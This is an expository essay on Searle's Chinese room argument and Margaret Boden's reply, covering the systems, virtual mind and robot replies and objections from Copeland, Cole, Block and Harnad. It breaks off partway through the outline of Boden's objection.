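# Boden's reply to the Chinese room, and whether understanding requires the causal powers of brains

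## The Chinese room and the two claims Boden disputes

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand a language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and concluded that no computer could. He also held that anything capable of understanding must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025) disputed both claims in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988).

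### Schank's restaurant stories

Searle started from programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing in the late 1970s. The programs answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story left unstated. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. A human reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say so. In a second version, the man is pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip, and the reader will answer yes.

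Schank's programs could give the same answers because they stored a description of how restaurant visits usually go, which Schank called a script. A program could use the script to connect the events in the story with the events that normally surround them. Schank used "understand" in a fairly technical sense. He wrote in 1978 that he meant his program SAM could "create a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" for each story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in *The Chinese Room Argument*.

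Searle disputed two bolder claims, which he attributed to partisans of AI, that the machine literally understands the story and that its workings explain how people understand stories. He added that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work. It would also apply to two other early language programs, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, and to any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer).

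### Inside the room

Searle proposes to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. So he imagines doing the computer's job himself, in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles.

People outside the room give the man inside a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back in response to the symbols in that batch. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

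An invented miniature shows what the work is like. Suppose the first batch consists of two cards. One has the shape 焦 on its left half and 没有 on its right half. The other has 高兴 on the left and 吃了 on the right. The second batch is a single slip, 汉堡焦了，他生气地走了, and the third is another slip, 他吃了汉堡吗. The rule-book has three rules:

1. Compare the left half of each card with the first slip. If the same shape turns up on the slip, put that card on the desk.
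2. If the second slip contains 吃 and ends in 吗, copy the right half of the card on the desk and push the copy under the door.
3. If there is no card on the desk, copy 不知道 instead.

The man finds 焦 on the first slip and puts the matching card on the desk. He sees that the second slip contains 吃 and ends in 吗, so he copies out 没有 and pushes it under the door. Someone outside who reads Chinese would understand the first slip as a story, "The hamburger was burnt, and he left angrily", the second as a question, "Did he eat the hamburger?", and the man's reply as the answer, "No". If the first slip had read 汉堡来了，他很高兴 ("The hamburger came, and he was very pleased"), the same rules would have led him to copy out 吃了 ("He did").

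At the end, the man knows that a mark on a card matched a mark on a slip, and what the rules required him to do in response. He does not know that the marks concern food, that the second slip contains a question, or that he has just denied something. If someone switched the right halves of the two cards, he would tell the people outside that the customer ate the burnt hamburger, without noticing anything wrong. He does understand the English words "compare", "copy" and "if", which he needs to do the job. Boden builds one of her main arguments on this understanding of English, which Searle mentions in passing as part of the set-up.

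Three rules would not fool anyone for long, so Searle asks his reader to suppose that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he so good at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The room would then pass the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and which counts a computer as intelligent if it can pass for human in typed conversation. Searle thinks a bigger rule-book makes no difference, because it only gives the man in the room more shapes to match.

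The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which he also answers. Judged from outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good. But he knows what the English words mean, whereas he answers the Chinese questions by moving around symbols that mean nothing to him. He says he understands some German but no Chinese at all.

Writers had imagined people doing the work of computers before Searle did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain language that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. In a 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence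 from Portuguese. Searle imagined himself as the operator and tested the theory by asking whether the operator understood.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

According to Searle, the man's handling of the Chinese symbols lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. The word has no special connection with intending to do things. In a passage reproduced in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Robot Intentionality II*, the philosopher John Haugeland gives the example of a belief that Cairo is hot, which is about Cairo. He points out that this is an odd relation, because a person can imagine, dread or look forward to a party that will never happen, whereas nothing can be inside a box that doesn't exist.

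Haugeland also separates original from derived intentionality. Ink marks that spell "Santa lives at the North Pole" have derived intentionality, because they are about Santa only when people use them to express a thought about him. The thought is about Santa in its own right, which makes its intentionality original. In the miniature above, the slip with 没有 on it has derived intentionality, because the readers outside take it as an answer about a hamburger. The dispute is over whether running the program produces any original intentionality.

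Searle explains why it doesn't by distinguishing syntax from semantics. The syntax of a set of symbols is their form, together with the rules for handling them, and their semantics is what they mean. Each of the three toy rules mentions only shapes and positions, and Searle calls such operations "formal". In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, he argued more generally that programs are purely formal, human minds have contents, and form by itself is not enough for content, so programs by themselves are not enough for minds. The room is his evidence that form is not enough for content.

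A physical system implements a program (Searle and Boden also say "instantiates") when its states change as the program prescribes. An electronic computer can do this, and so can a man with a rule-book, which is why Searle thinks he can stand in for the computer. Searle and Boden disagree about whether implementing a program involves more than handling forms.

The theory of mind most threatened here is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to being a doorstop, which depends on what a thing does. If pain is whatever state bodily damage typically causes and the sufferer tries to escape, then a creature without neurons could be in pain, and there seems to be no reason in principle why a computer could not have mental states too. Computational theories of mind are versions of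 functionalism that define mental states by their role in processing information.

Searle's stated target is a narrower view he called strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer thereby understands and has other mental states, and that its program explains human cognition. He has no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. A functionalist need not accept strong AI in the form the room suggests. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends functionalism, has pointed out that an isolated question-answerer is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who sees things and acts on them.

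### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the case against strong AI to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A "computing system" here is anything, human or otherwise, that can run a program, so Searle himself qualifies. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise requires only that some program would produce understanding. Searle must therefore remain ignorant whatever rule-book he follows, not just when he follows a particular one such as Schank's. He writes that he still understands nothing, whatever formal program he is given. The philosopher Mark Sprevak has questioned whether a man in a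 room could run every program. The more familiar objections concern whose understanding is at issue. On the systems reply, for instance, the whole made of man, rule-book and papers understands Chinese, and the man's own ignorance is irrelevant.

The argument attempts less than people sometimes credit it with. It allows that machines can think, since Searle counts brains as machines and says that only a machine could think, though only a very special kind. It also leaves open whether programs play a part in human understanding. When Searle understands a story in English, he may still be manipulating formal symbols, just more of them than in the room. He finds this incredible and says that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe it, but he admits that he has not shown it to be false. The 1980 paper is therefore closer to a challenge than a refutation of the claim that programs explain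 human understanding.

The claim about brains needs a further premise, which the Chinese room argument does not support. Searle assumes, as a matter of empirical fact, that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. If they are, and no program is sufficient, then brains cannot produce intentionality simply by running a program. He also infers that any other mechanism that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, an inference he calls trivial. Anyone building a mind would have to duplicate those powers, and writing programs would not be enough.

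### Boden's essay and its two targets

Searle's paper appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* along with comments by 27 researchers and his replies to them. He had already given the argument in talks at several universities, and in the paper he answers the objections he had heard most often there. In January 1990 he presented the argument to general readers in *Scientific American*, where he summed up strong AI in the slogan that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue. The argument drew so many replies that by 1991 Pat Hayes, a computer scientist, could define cognitive science as a continuing effort to prove Searle wrong.

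Boden came to the debate with degrees in medicine and philosophy from Cambridge and further study in psychology at Harvard, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025). She joined Sussex as a lecturer in philosophy in 1965 and became the founding dean of its School of Cognitive and Computing Studies. Her reply to Searle first appeared on pages 238–251 of her book *Computer Models of Mind* (1988). She reprinted it as a separate essay, directly after Searle's paper, in her anthology *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990). MIT Press's later collection *Mind Design III* also prints the two one after the other. Boden died on 18 July 2025, according to Academia Europaea's page *Margaret Boden*. On 30 September, Semafor's *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) reported that Searle had died at 93.

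Boden attributes two main claims to Searle and says both are mistaken. The first is that computational theories are purely formal and so cannot help us understand mental processes. The second is that computer hardware obviously lacks the right causal powers to generate mental processes, whereas "neuroprotein", her word for brain matter, has them.

Boden words the first claim more harshly than Searle's paper warrants, since he accepted weak AI and left open that a program might be part of the explanation of understanding. They would still disagree if the wording were softer. If programs are purely formal, and form alone never produces meaning, it is hard to see how a theory in the form of a program could explain what understanding is. Boden replies that programs are not purely formal, because running one makes things happen, and that running one already involves some understanding, at least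 of the rule-book.

Boden replies to the claim about hardware that the brain's chemistry matters to psychology for the information it carries, and that untrained intuition is a poor guide to which other materials could do the same work. This second reply could be right even if her first is wrong, in which case a machine made of metal and silicon might understand Chinese, but not because of its program alone.

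## Whether the whole system could understand

Searle argues that running the program produces no understanding of Chinese, since the man who runs it has none. Critics who raise the most common objection accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is the wrong thing to ask about.

### The man as a processor

A computer has a central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions one after another. It also has a memory, which holds the program, the data and the results of half-finished steps. People who expect a computer to understand Chinese some day don't expect the processor to do it alone. In the room, the man does the processor's work, while the rule-book, the batches of Chinese writing and his scratch paper serve as the memory. According to the systems reply, any understanding would belong to all of this together. As an argument it runs:

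1. If running a program for Chinese produced understanding, the whole system that ran it would have that understanding.
2. The man is only one part of the system.
3. What is false of a part may be true of the whole.
4. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to understand it.

Many supporters go further and say that the system, meaning the man, program, paper and the rest together, does understand Chinese. In a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, the philosopher Ned Block separates this positive claim from the negative claim that Searle's argument has a gap. A person can accept the negative claim and doubt the positive one, and most of what follows supports only the negative one.

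It is hard to believe that the toy room with two cards and three rules, taken as a whole, knows what a hamburger is. But the systems reply is about a room with an enormous rule-book that lets it pass for a native speaker. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks that such a room would have to understand Chinese, and that Searle contradicts himself by describing a machine that speaks the language without understanding it. Searle does not contradict himself, because he accepts that the room gives the right answers and disputes only that right answers are enough for understanding.

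Boden sympathizes with the critics here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that the man in the room, unlike a computer's processor, is a conscious agent. Searle asks his readers to see the system from the point of view of one component, so they naturally overlook the system as a whole.

### Searle's answers

Searle answers by changing the story so that the man memorises the rule-book and all the Chinese symbols, and does every calculation in his head. He no longer needs the room and can work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

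In the toy example, he would write 没有 from memory instead of copying it from a card, but he still would not know what it meant.

This has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it with a later argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory and keeps in a notebook what other people keep in their heads. If Otto can regain abilities by moving information out of his head, then Searle's man should be able to gain the room's abilities by moving its contents into his own. The man does gain one of them, since he can now answer Chinese questions anywhere. Searle says the man gains no understanding because the room had none.

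Searle also says that he is embarrassed to answer the systems reply at all, because he can't see how anyone outside the grip of an ideology could believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". This is an intuition, and most people probably share it. But brains also seem strange when viewed at the level of their parts. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, such as squirting chemicals at its neighbours. Because none of the neurons understood English, they would find it hard to believe that their joint activity produced somebody who did, and they would be wrong. Cole concluded that we shouldn't trust a component's intuitions about the whole.

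Searle's other answer is that the systems reply would put minds everywhere. As far as he can tell, people credit the system with understanding only because it has the right inputs and outputs, with a program in between. But he thinks his stomach, heart and liver also process information at some level of description, and carry out any number of programs. Someone might object that the stomach takes in food, not information. Searle replies that the Chinese isn't information to the man either, only to the people outside, who could treat his digestion as information too. As an example of where this view could lead, Searle cites the AI researcher John McCarthy, who wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If that were right, Searle says, AI could never explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

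Supporters of the systems reply don't have to follow McCarthy. They claim that a program good enough to converse like a native speaker would produce understanding, and there is no reason to think that stomachs run one. If an interpreter, free to assign meanings as he liked, took a particular lunch to stand for "Did he eat the hamburger?", the stomach's output would have to stand for a sensible answer. A slightly different lunch would have to bring a suitably different answer, and this would have to hold even for lunches that nobody has eaten yet. The interpreter could meet these requirements only by writing the conversation himself.

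The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, grants the difference. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), a debate conducted by email, he says that the symbols of a system that passed the Turing test could be systematically interpreted as conversation, and that a stone or a thermostat could not be interpreted this way. He denies that this would give the system a mind. The stomach objection therefore does not reduce the systems reply to absurdity, but Searle can still ask why being interpretable as a conversation should make anything understand.

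### From the man to the system

The philosopher Jack Copeland leaves open whether the system understands and examines only Searle's inference. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, he calls the man Joe Soap and reduces the original argument to one premise and a conclusion: no amount of symbol manipulation by Joe enables Joe to understand the Chinese, so no amount of it enables the system to understand the Chinese. Copeland compares this with another argument of the same form, in which Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, so the company that employs him has never sold pyjamas to Korea. The company may have a whole department that sells only pyjamas to Korea. Both arguments are invalid because their premises could be true and their conclusions false.

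In a later version, Copeland calls the man Clerk, and the organisation has taxable assets in Japan though Clerk has none. The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects that this is nothing like the Chinese room, because company law creates organisations precisely so that they can own things in place of individuals. That is true, but it doesn't make the inference valid. Copeland needs only one case in which an argument of this form has a true premise and a false conclusion, and it doesn't matter how the company came to have its assets. If Searle thinks that understanding differs from owning assets in a way that justifies his own inference, he has to explain how in an additional premise.

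The memorising answer supplies what was missing. Copeland finds two further premises in it:

- The system is a part of Joe.
- If Joe can't do something, then no part of Joe can do it.

With these added, the argument is valid. If Joe can't understand Chinese, no part of him can, and the system is a part of him. But the argument now depends on the second premise, which Copeland calls the "Part-Of" principle, and Searle gives no reason to believe it.

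Copeland thinks it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one of his examples, catching a cricket ball. Parts of the catcher's brain solve tensor equations (a kind of equation that relates quantities in several dimensions) to get the hand to the right place. Most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve a tensor equation, so a part of a person seems to do something the person can't.

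A sceptic may doubt that the brain solves any equations, since the ball's flight also conforms to equations and nobody says that the ball solves them. Copeland's more elaborate example avoids this difficulty. AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain, without impairing any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The researchers type in formulae, and the proofs appear on a screen. The victim watches but understands none of it, and he can't prove the theorems even though a part of him can.

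Searle could insist that the victim can now prove theorems, since a part of him does, and merely doesn't realise it. This would save the principle, but if the victim's sincere denial can be dismissed, so can that of the man who has memorised the program and says he understands no Chinese. Searle's case depends on taking that man at his word.

Searle might do better to say that the patch of brain doesn't prove anything, but only shuffles symbols, and that the researchers read the results as proofs. This seems to me his most natural reply, but then he is assuming that shuffling symbols never amounts to a mental achievement, which is what the room was supposed to give us a reason to believe.

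Nor can he easily say that the principle holds for understanding in particular because only whole persons understand things. Copeland quotes him as finding nothing odd in the statement that his brain understands English. (Boden does find it odd, and her argument about the robot turns on the difference between a brain and a person.)

Damper calls the kidnapping story wildly implausible, and Harnad has a low opinion of such invented cases generally. But a man who memorises a program for fluent Chinese and runs it in his head is hardly more plausible. Anyone who accepts that case as a test of strong AI should also accept the kidnapping story as a test of the Part-Of principle.

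None of this is meant to show that the room understands Chinese. Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question if it is the claim that the room does understand, and he thinks that Schank's program SAM, at least, understood nothing. Damper replies that if the systems reply is only the claim that the system *could* understand, it already includes Copeland's point. On that weaker reading, the two have little to disagree about.

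### Two minds in one head

The memorising answer also depends on the assumption that a man who has memorised the system has become the system. Cole and Block both deny this. Block points out that the scratch paper and the rule-book are harder to see once the man has memorised them, but they are still there. The same steps take place as before, except that he copies symbols between remembered sheets instead of paper ones. If the system in the room understood Chinese, then so does the system in his head, and he has a second mind in addition to his own.

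To distinguish the man from the Chinese speaker he simulates, Block imagines the simulation as a nine-to-five job. During working hours, the man does whatever the program says. If somebody speaks English to him then, he gives the response the program prescribes. This might be a request, in Chinese, to speak Chinese, or even a badly pronounced "No speak English", which the simulated Chinese speaker once memorised and which the man may not recognise as English. He sometimes glances at his watch, but this isn't part of the Chinese speaker's behaviour, just as the heat from a computer isn't part of its program. After five, he reacts to Chinese like anyone else who speaks only English.

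On Block's view, the man's body "houses two genuinely distinct intelligent systems", as quoted by Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi. The man is aware of following instructions and consulting his memory, but not of the Chinese speaker's thoughts. Block says Searle wrongly treats this lack of awareness as evidence that there are no such thoughts. In real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of another.

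Searle had already considered a version of this in 1980. Suppose the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. Searle says the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows what a hamburger is and that the stories are set in restaurants. The Chinese subsystem knows only which shapes to write after which, such as "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle". He says it is just the part of the English subsystem that manipulates meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

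The man knows that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", since he follows the rules. If there were a Chinese speaker as well, she would presumably know nothing about squiggles, just as an English speaker knows nothing about the firing of the neurons that let her speak English. Searle has described what the operator knows and attributed it to the subsystem, which leaves open whether the subsystem knows anything else. The Chinese system depends on the English-speaking man to run, but it doesn't follow that its thoughts, if it has any, are among his.

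Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist, objects to the memorising answer in a debate he published with colleagues. He argues that a man who consciously follows the rules isn't running the program, because he can decide to stop and take a nap. The man is like a programmer who traces through a program with pencil and paper to find a mistake, and so simulates a computer without being one. If the man absorbed the rules so deeply that they ran without any decision on his part, Hayes would agree that the program was running. But he would then expect the man to go into a kind of coma whenever someone spoke Chinese to him, while something else took over his hearing, attention and jaw.

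Donald Perlis, another computer scientist, didn't accept the point about naps. Computers routinely interrupt one program to work on another, and a user can suspend a program halfway through and resume it later. Nobody concludes from this that the program was never running. Perlis seems right, and if he is, Searle's man does run the program.

Hayes also raises a question that is harder to dismiss. What would happen if someone asked the outdoor man, in Chinese, what he has in his left trouser pocket? The Chinese speaker might deny all knowledge of trousers, or the man's hand might go to his pocket without his knowing why. Searle doesn't say which. Damper thinks this sort of gap is the real weakness of the thought experiment. The usual defence is that it doesn't matter whether anyone could actually memorise such a program or run it fast enough. But Searle claims to know what it would be like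 to do this, and Damper says nobody knows, because the feat is so far beyond human ability.

### Virtual minds

According to the virtual mind reply, if the room contains a Chinese-speaking mind besides the man's, that mind need not be identical with any physical thing, even the whole system. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, suggested this reply in 1980, when the Chinese room first appeared in print, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. On this view, the question is whether running the program creates understanding, and that understanding need not belong to the man or to the system.

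"Virtual" has a technical sense here. A computer's circuits switch between two voltages, which programmers treat as ones and zeros. Certain patterns of ones and zeros make up instructions, and long sequences of instructions make up, say, a chess game or a document. Each level exists because of what happens at the level below, but a programmer can work on one without thinking about the others. A video game character, for example, may be brave and good with a sword, though the console running her is neither. The console can also run a cowardly character at the same time. According to the virtual mind reply, a mind may be related to the system that runs it in roughly the way the character is related to the console.

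A critic may say that a virtual mind wouldn't really understand, just as a character in a game isn't really brave. The comparison explains how one physical system could support several distinct agents, but it isn't evidence that any of them has a mind.

Perlis develops the idea for the man outdoors. The man's brain produces his mind. By following the rules, his mind then does the low-level work that produces a second mind, so the second depends on the first rather than simply running alongside it. The man would therefore be to the Chinese speaker roughly what his own neurons are to him, and nobody expects neurons to know the thoughts they help produce.

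The philosopher John Haugeland makes a similar objection. He says Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that a theory says are enough to produce *another* mind. Searle is only the implementer, so his failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing at the same time. In the same paper, Maudlin used an imaginary computer made of water buckets to argue against the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness, but he still thought Searle hadn't answered this objection.

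Cole gives the fullest argument that the Chinese speaker, if there is one, couldn't be Searle, the man in the room. He complains that Searle says little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about customers in restaurants, but Searle wants his conclusion to cover a room that could talk about anything, including itself. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", or ask for an opinion of Mao. The answers won't give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. Apart from his willingness to keep working, his personality doesn't affect them, so if anyone means those answers, it isn't Searle.

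In *Searle's Inside Man*, the pseudonymous essayist Zinbiel imagines putting the same question to the operator in English and in Chinese. Asked in English whether he knows what the people outside have been discussing, the operator guesses that he has been working through some sort of language program, probably for Chinese. The same question in Chinese gets the answer "Of course I know". The operator helps produce that answer too, but his contribution is superficial. To explain why the two answers differ, one would have to look in the program.

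### One program, two speakers

In 1991 Cole argued that the Chinese speaker couldn't be the whole system either. He imagined a single program that answers questions in Chinese and in Korean, with the answers in each language expressing a different set of memories, beliefs and wishes.

Cole gives no biographies, so the two here are invented. When questioned in Chinese, the room answers as a retired schoolteacher from Chengdu who can't swim. When questioned in Korean, it answers as a young diver from Busan. If asked in Chinese, the teacher says she doesn't know any Korean. The diver says the same about Chinese, and the man in the room understands neither of them.

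Now suppose, for the sake of argument, that running the program does produce understanding and that the answers are sincere. Then:

1. The mind that understands the Chinese questions knows no Korean.
2. The mind that understands the Korean questions knows Korean.
3. Nothing can both know Korean and not know it, so these are two minds.
4. There is only one man, and only one system made up of the man, the rule-book and the papers.
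5. Two minds can't both be identical with one thing, so at least one of them isn't the man, and at least one of them isn't the system.

There is no more reason to identify the system with the teacher than with the diver, so choosing either would be arbitrary. Cole infers that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

Cole's argument depends heavily on taking the answers at face value. A bilingual novelist could write letters as the teacher and as the diver and have each deny knowing the other's language, though one mind that knew both Chinese and Korean would be behind both. A supporter of the plain systems reply could say that the system likewise understands both languages and plays two parts. The man can't be in the novelist's position, because he doesn't understand what he is writing. Cole's argument is therefore better at separating the possible understander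 from the man than from the system, but separating it from the man is enough to answer Searle.

The whole argument is also conditional. If there is understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle. A person who thinks the program produces two sets of answers without any understanding can accept every step.

### In Searle's defence

Harnad thinks that all of this misses what Searle achieved. Nobody can look into another mind, so before 1980 anyone could suppose that a computer with a perfect command of Chinese understood it. Searle noticed that if understanding comes from running a program, no matter what runs it, then he can test the claim by running the program himself, and he finds that he understands no Chinese when he does.

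In the debate that Hayes and colleagues published, Harnad adds a step to the narrow argument by claiming that if Searle ran the right program, neither he nor anyone or anything else inside him would understand Chinese. Harnad admits that this is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof. It is logically possible that Searle would come to understand Chinese or acquire a second mind. But we can't prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and we reasonably conclude that it doesn't. According to Harnad, people believe in the second mind only because they have read meanings into the symbols and forgotten that the meanings are their own.

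Perlis objects that Harnad assumes the point in dispute. According to the theory under test, running the program will produce a mind at a higher level. Saying that nothing else inside Searle understands just asserts that the theory is false, and the story of the room adds no support for that claim. Searle can report only on his own mind, so we can't learn from his report whether there is another.

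The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose applies the same intuition to a larger system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that Paul and Patricia Churchland had suggested making the man one of very many people, each doing a small part of the work, as neurons do. Searle answered by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who pass signals to one another, and said that they obviously don't understand Chinese, individually or as a group. Penrose expands this gym to the size of India. He finds it very implausible that carrying out the procedure should give rise to "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that makes no difference to the consciousness of the person doing it.

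The gym is a worse case for Searle than the room in one respect, although it certainly sounds implausible that the gym could understand Chinese. Nobody in the gym has memorised everything, so he can't say that the system is just a part of one of the players. If he argues that the players together don't understand Chinese because none of them does individually, he relies on an inference that Copeland rejects. There also seems to be no reason why a Chinese speaker's thoughts should make any difference to the players' consciousness, just as Cole's conscious neurons would notice nothing when their owner understood a joke.

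The psychologist Christian Kaernbach studied this question in an experiment published in 2005. He taught people the rules of a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. In a field with the five numbers from 0 to 4, for example, counting starts again at 0 after 4, so 3 plus 4 makes 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. If D stood for 3, E for 4 and C for 2, a participant would learn only that D and E give C. The participants began with a table of rules and eventually memorized it, much as Searle's man does with his rule-book.

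People who hadn't heard what the letters stood for mastered the rules but didn't report knowing what the letters meant, just as Searle would expect. Kaernbach then used reaction times to look for understanding that the participants couldn't report. He presumably reasoned that a hidden mind doing arithmetic would find some sums harder than others, which would affect how long the answers took. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that his test of the virtual mind reply had negative results.

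The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to follow rules for symbols without finding out what the symbols mean. It is much weaker evidence against virtual minds, because supporters of the virtual mind reply would have predicted the same result. They have no reason to think that learning a table of sums would create a second mind, since the table is far simpler than a program that could discuss its breakfast and its attitude to Mao.

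If we grant Searle his description of the man, he defeats the version of strong AI in the narrow argument, on which whatever runs the right program thereby understands Chinese. To avoid this objection, a defender of strong AI has to say that running the program produces a mind that may not be the mind of whatever runs it. This claim is just as ambitious, and the Chinese room doesn't refute it, because the claim predicts that the man won't understand Chinese.

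These arguments don't give a reason to believe that the whole system understands. Copeland's logical points would hold even if no computer ever understood anything, and Cole's two speakers exist only if the program produces understanding. When Harnad accused Perlis of having no case for computationalism, the view that the right program is enough for a mind, Perlis replied that he was only saying Searle hadn't disproved it, and that he knew of nobody who had offered a proof.

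## The robot, the brain and the person

Some of Searle's critics accept that neither the room nor anything in it understands Chinese. They think this is because the room has no contact with hamburgers. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one, or have heard about hamburgers and related what they heard to things they already knew. The man in the room has only the written Chinese word for "hamburger", and he doesn't know that it refers to food.

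### A computer with a body

These critics propose putting the computer inside a robot. Searle heard this "robot reply" at Yale. The robot's program would control a television camera for seeing and arms and legs for acting, and the robot would do something very much like walking around, hammering nails, eating and drinking. According to the reply, such a robot would genuinely understand, unlike Schank's computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden among those who have endorsed some version of this reply, along with the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and Tim Crane.

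Boden uses bean sprouts as her example of something the robot might see, so suppose the robot is a cook. It receives an order for 豆芽, the Chinese for bean sprouts. The camera scans the counter, the program picks out a heap of thin, pale, curved shapes, and the computer stores the symbol 豆芽 along with their position. Because this symbol matches the one in the order, the program sends a command to the arm, which picks up the bean sprouts and throws them into a wok. If the counter is empty, the robot looks in the fridge.

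The symbol now has a causal connection with bean sprouts in both directions. Bean sprouts in front of the camera make the computer store the symbol, and storing it makes the hand reach for them. The shape 焦 on the card in the toy room had no such connection with burnt food, and only led the man to copy another shape.

### Searle's two answers

Searle replies first that his critics have conceded his point, because anyone who thinks a computer needs a camera and limbs before it can understand has admitted that handling symbols isn't enough. Crane, who ends up with a version of the robot reply himself, agrees. He wrote in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) that meaning "might begin to get a foothold" if the outside world had some impact on the room, and that to accept this is to concede that thinking can't be simply symbol manipulation.

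A critic who makes this concession can no longer claim that a program is enough by itself, whatever it is connected to. But the critic can still be a functionalist, because the causal roles that matter to a functionalist can include what in the outside world causes a state and what the state makes the body do. Searle at one point describes strong AI as the view that a program "with the right input and output" is sufficient for intentionality, which seems to allow for a camera and an arm.

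Searle's other answer is to imagine himself inside the robot, in place of its computer. As before, he gets Chinese symbols and English rules for matching them. Unknown to him, some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back drive its motors. In the robot cook, he would get two strips of paper with 豆芽 ("bean sprouts") on them, one with the order and one from the camera. Following his rule-book, he would hand back a card with 抓 ("grab") on it, and the robot's metal hand would close on some bean sprouts. He wouldn't know about the hand or the kitchen, or that he was inside a robot.

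Searle calls himself the robot's homunculus, the little man that, according to critics, some theories of perception place inside the head to observe what the senses take in. Unlike the traditional homunculus, he doesn't know what is going on. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states, since it moves only because of its wiring and program, and that he has none of the relevant kind himself.

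Searle gives a fuller reason for the second half of this conclusion when he discusses a robot that behaves just like a human being. He admits that people who met it couldn't resist crediting it with a mind. But if they learned that a man inside was matching symbols he couldn't read, they would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle thinks we credit the robot with mental states to explain its behaviour, and have no reason to do so once we can explain the behaviour without them.

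Georges Rey, a defender of functionalism, describes a "modest mind", a computational system that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translates Chinese into and out of an internal code. He argues that to explain what this system does, we would have to attribute to it the same states we attribute to a normal Chinese speaker.

Searle's reasoning has another problem. A complete account of how neurons fire and muscles contract would presumably explain a human cook's behaviour too, and nobody would conclude that she had no mind. Searle would say that her neurons cause mental states and the man's card-matching doesn't. He may be right, but then finding a mechanism behind the robot's behaviour doesn't count against its having a mind. He needs a reason to think that this particular mechanism doesn't produce one.

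### Boden's objection

Boden thinks that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. Her objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The man has replaced the robot's computer, so he plays the part of its brain.
2. Intentional states, such as seeing bean sprouts or understanding English, belong to people and not to their brains.
3. The brain is the causal basis of these states, which means that its activity makes it possible for the person to have them.
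4. So if the robot understood Chinese, it would be the robot that understood, and not its brain.
5. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the robot fails to understand it.

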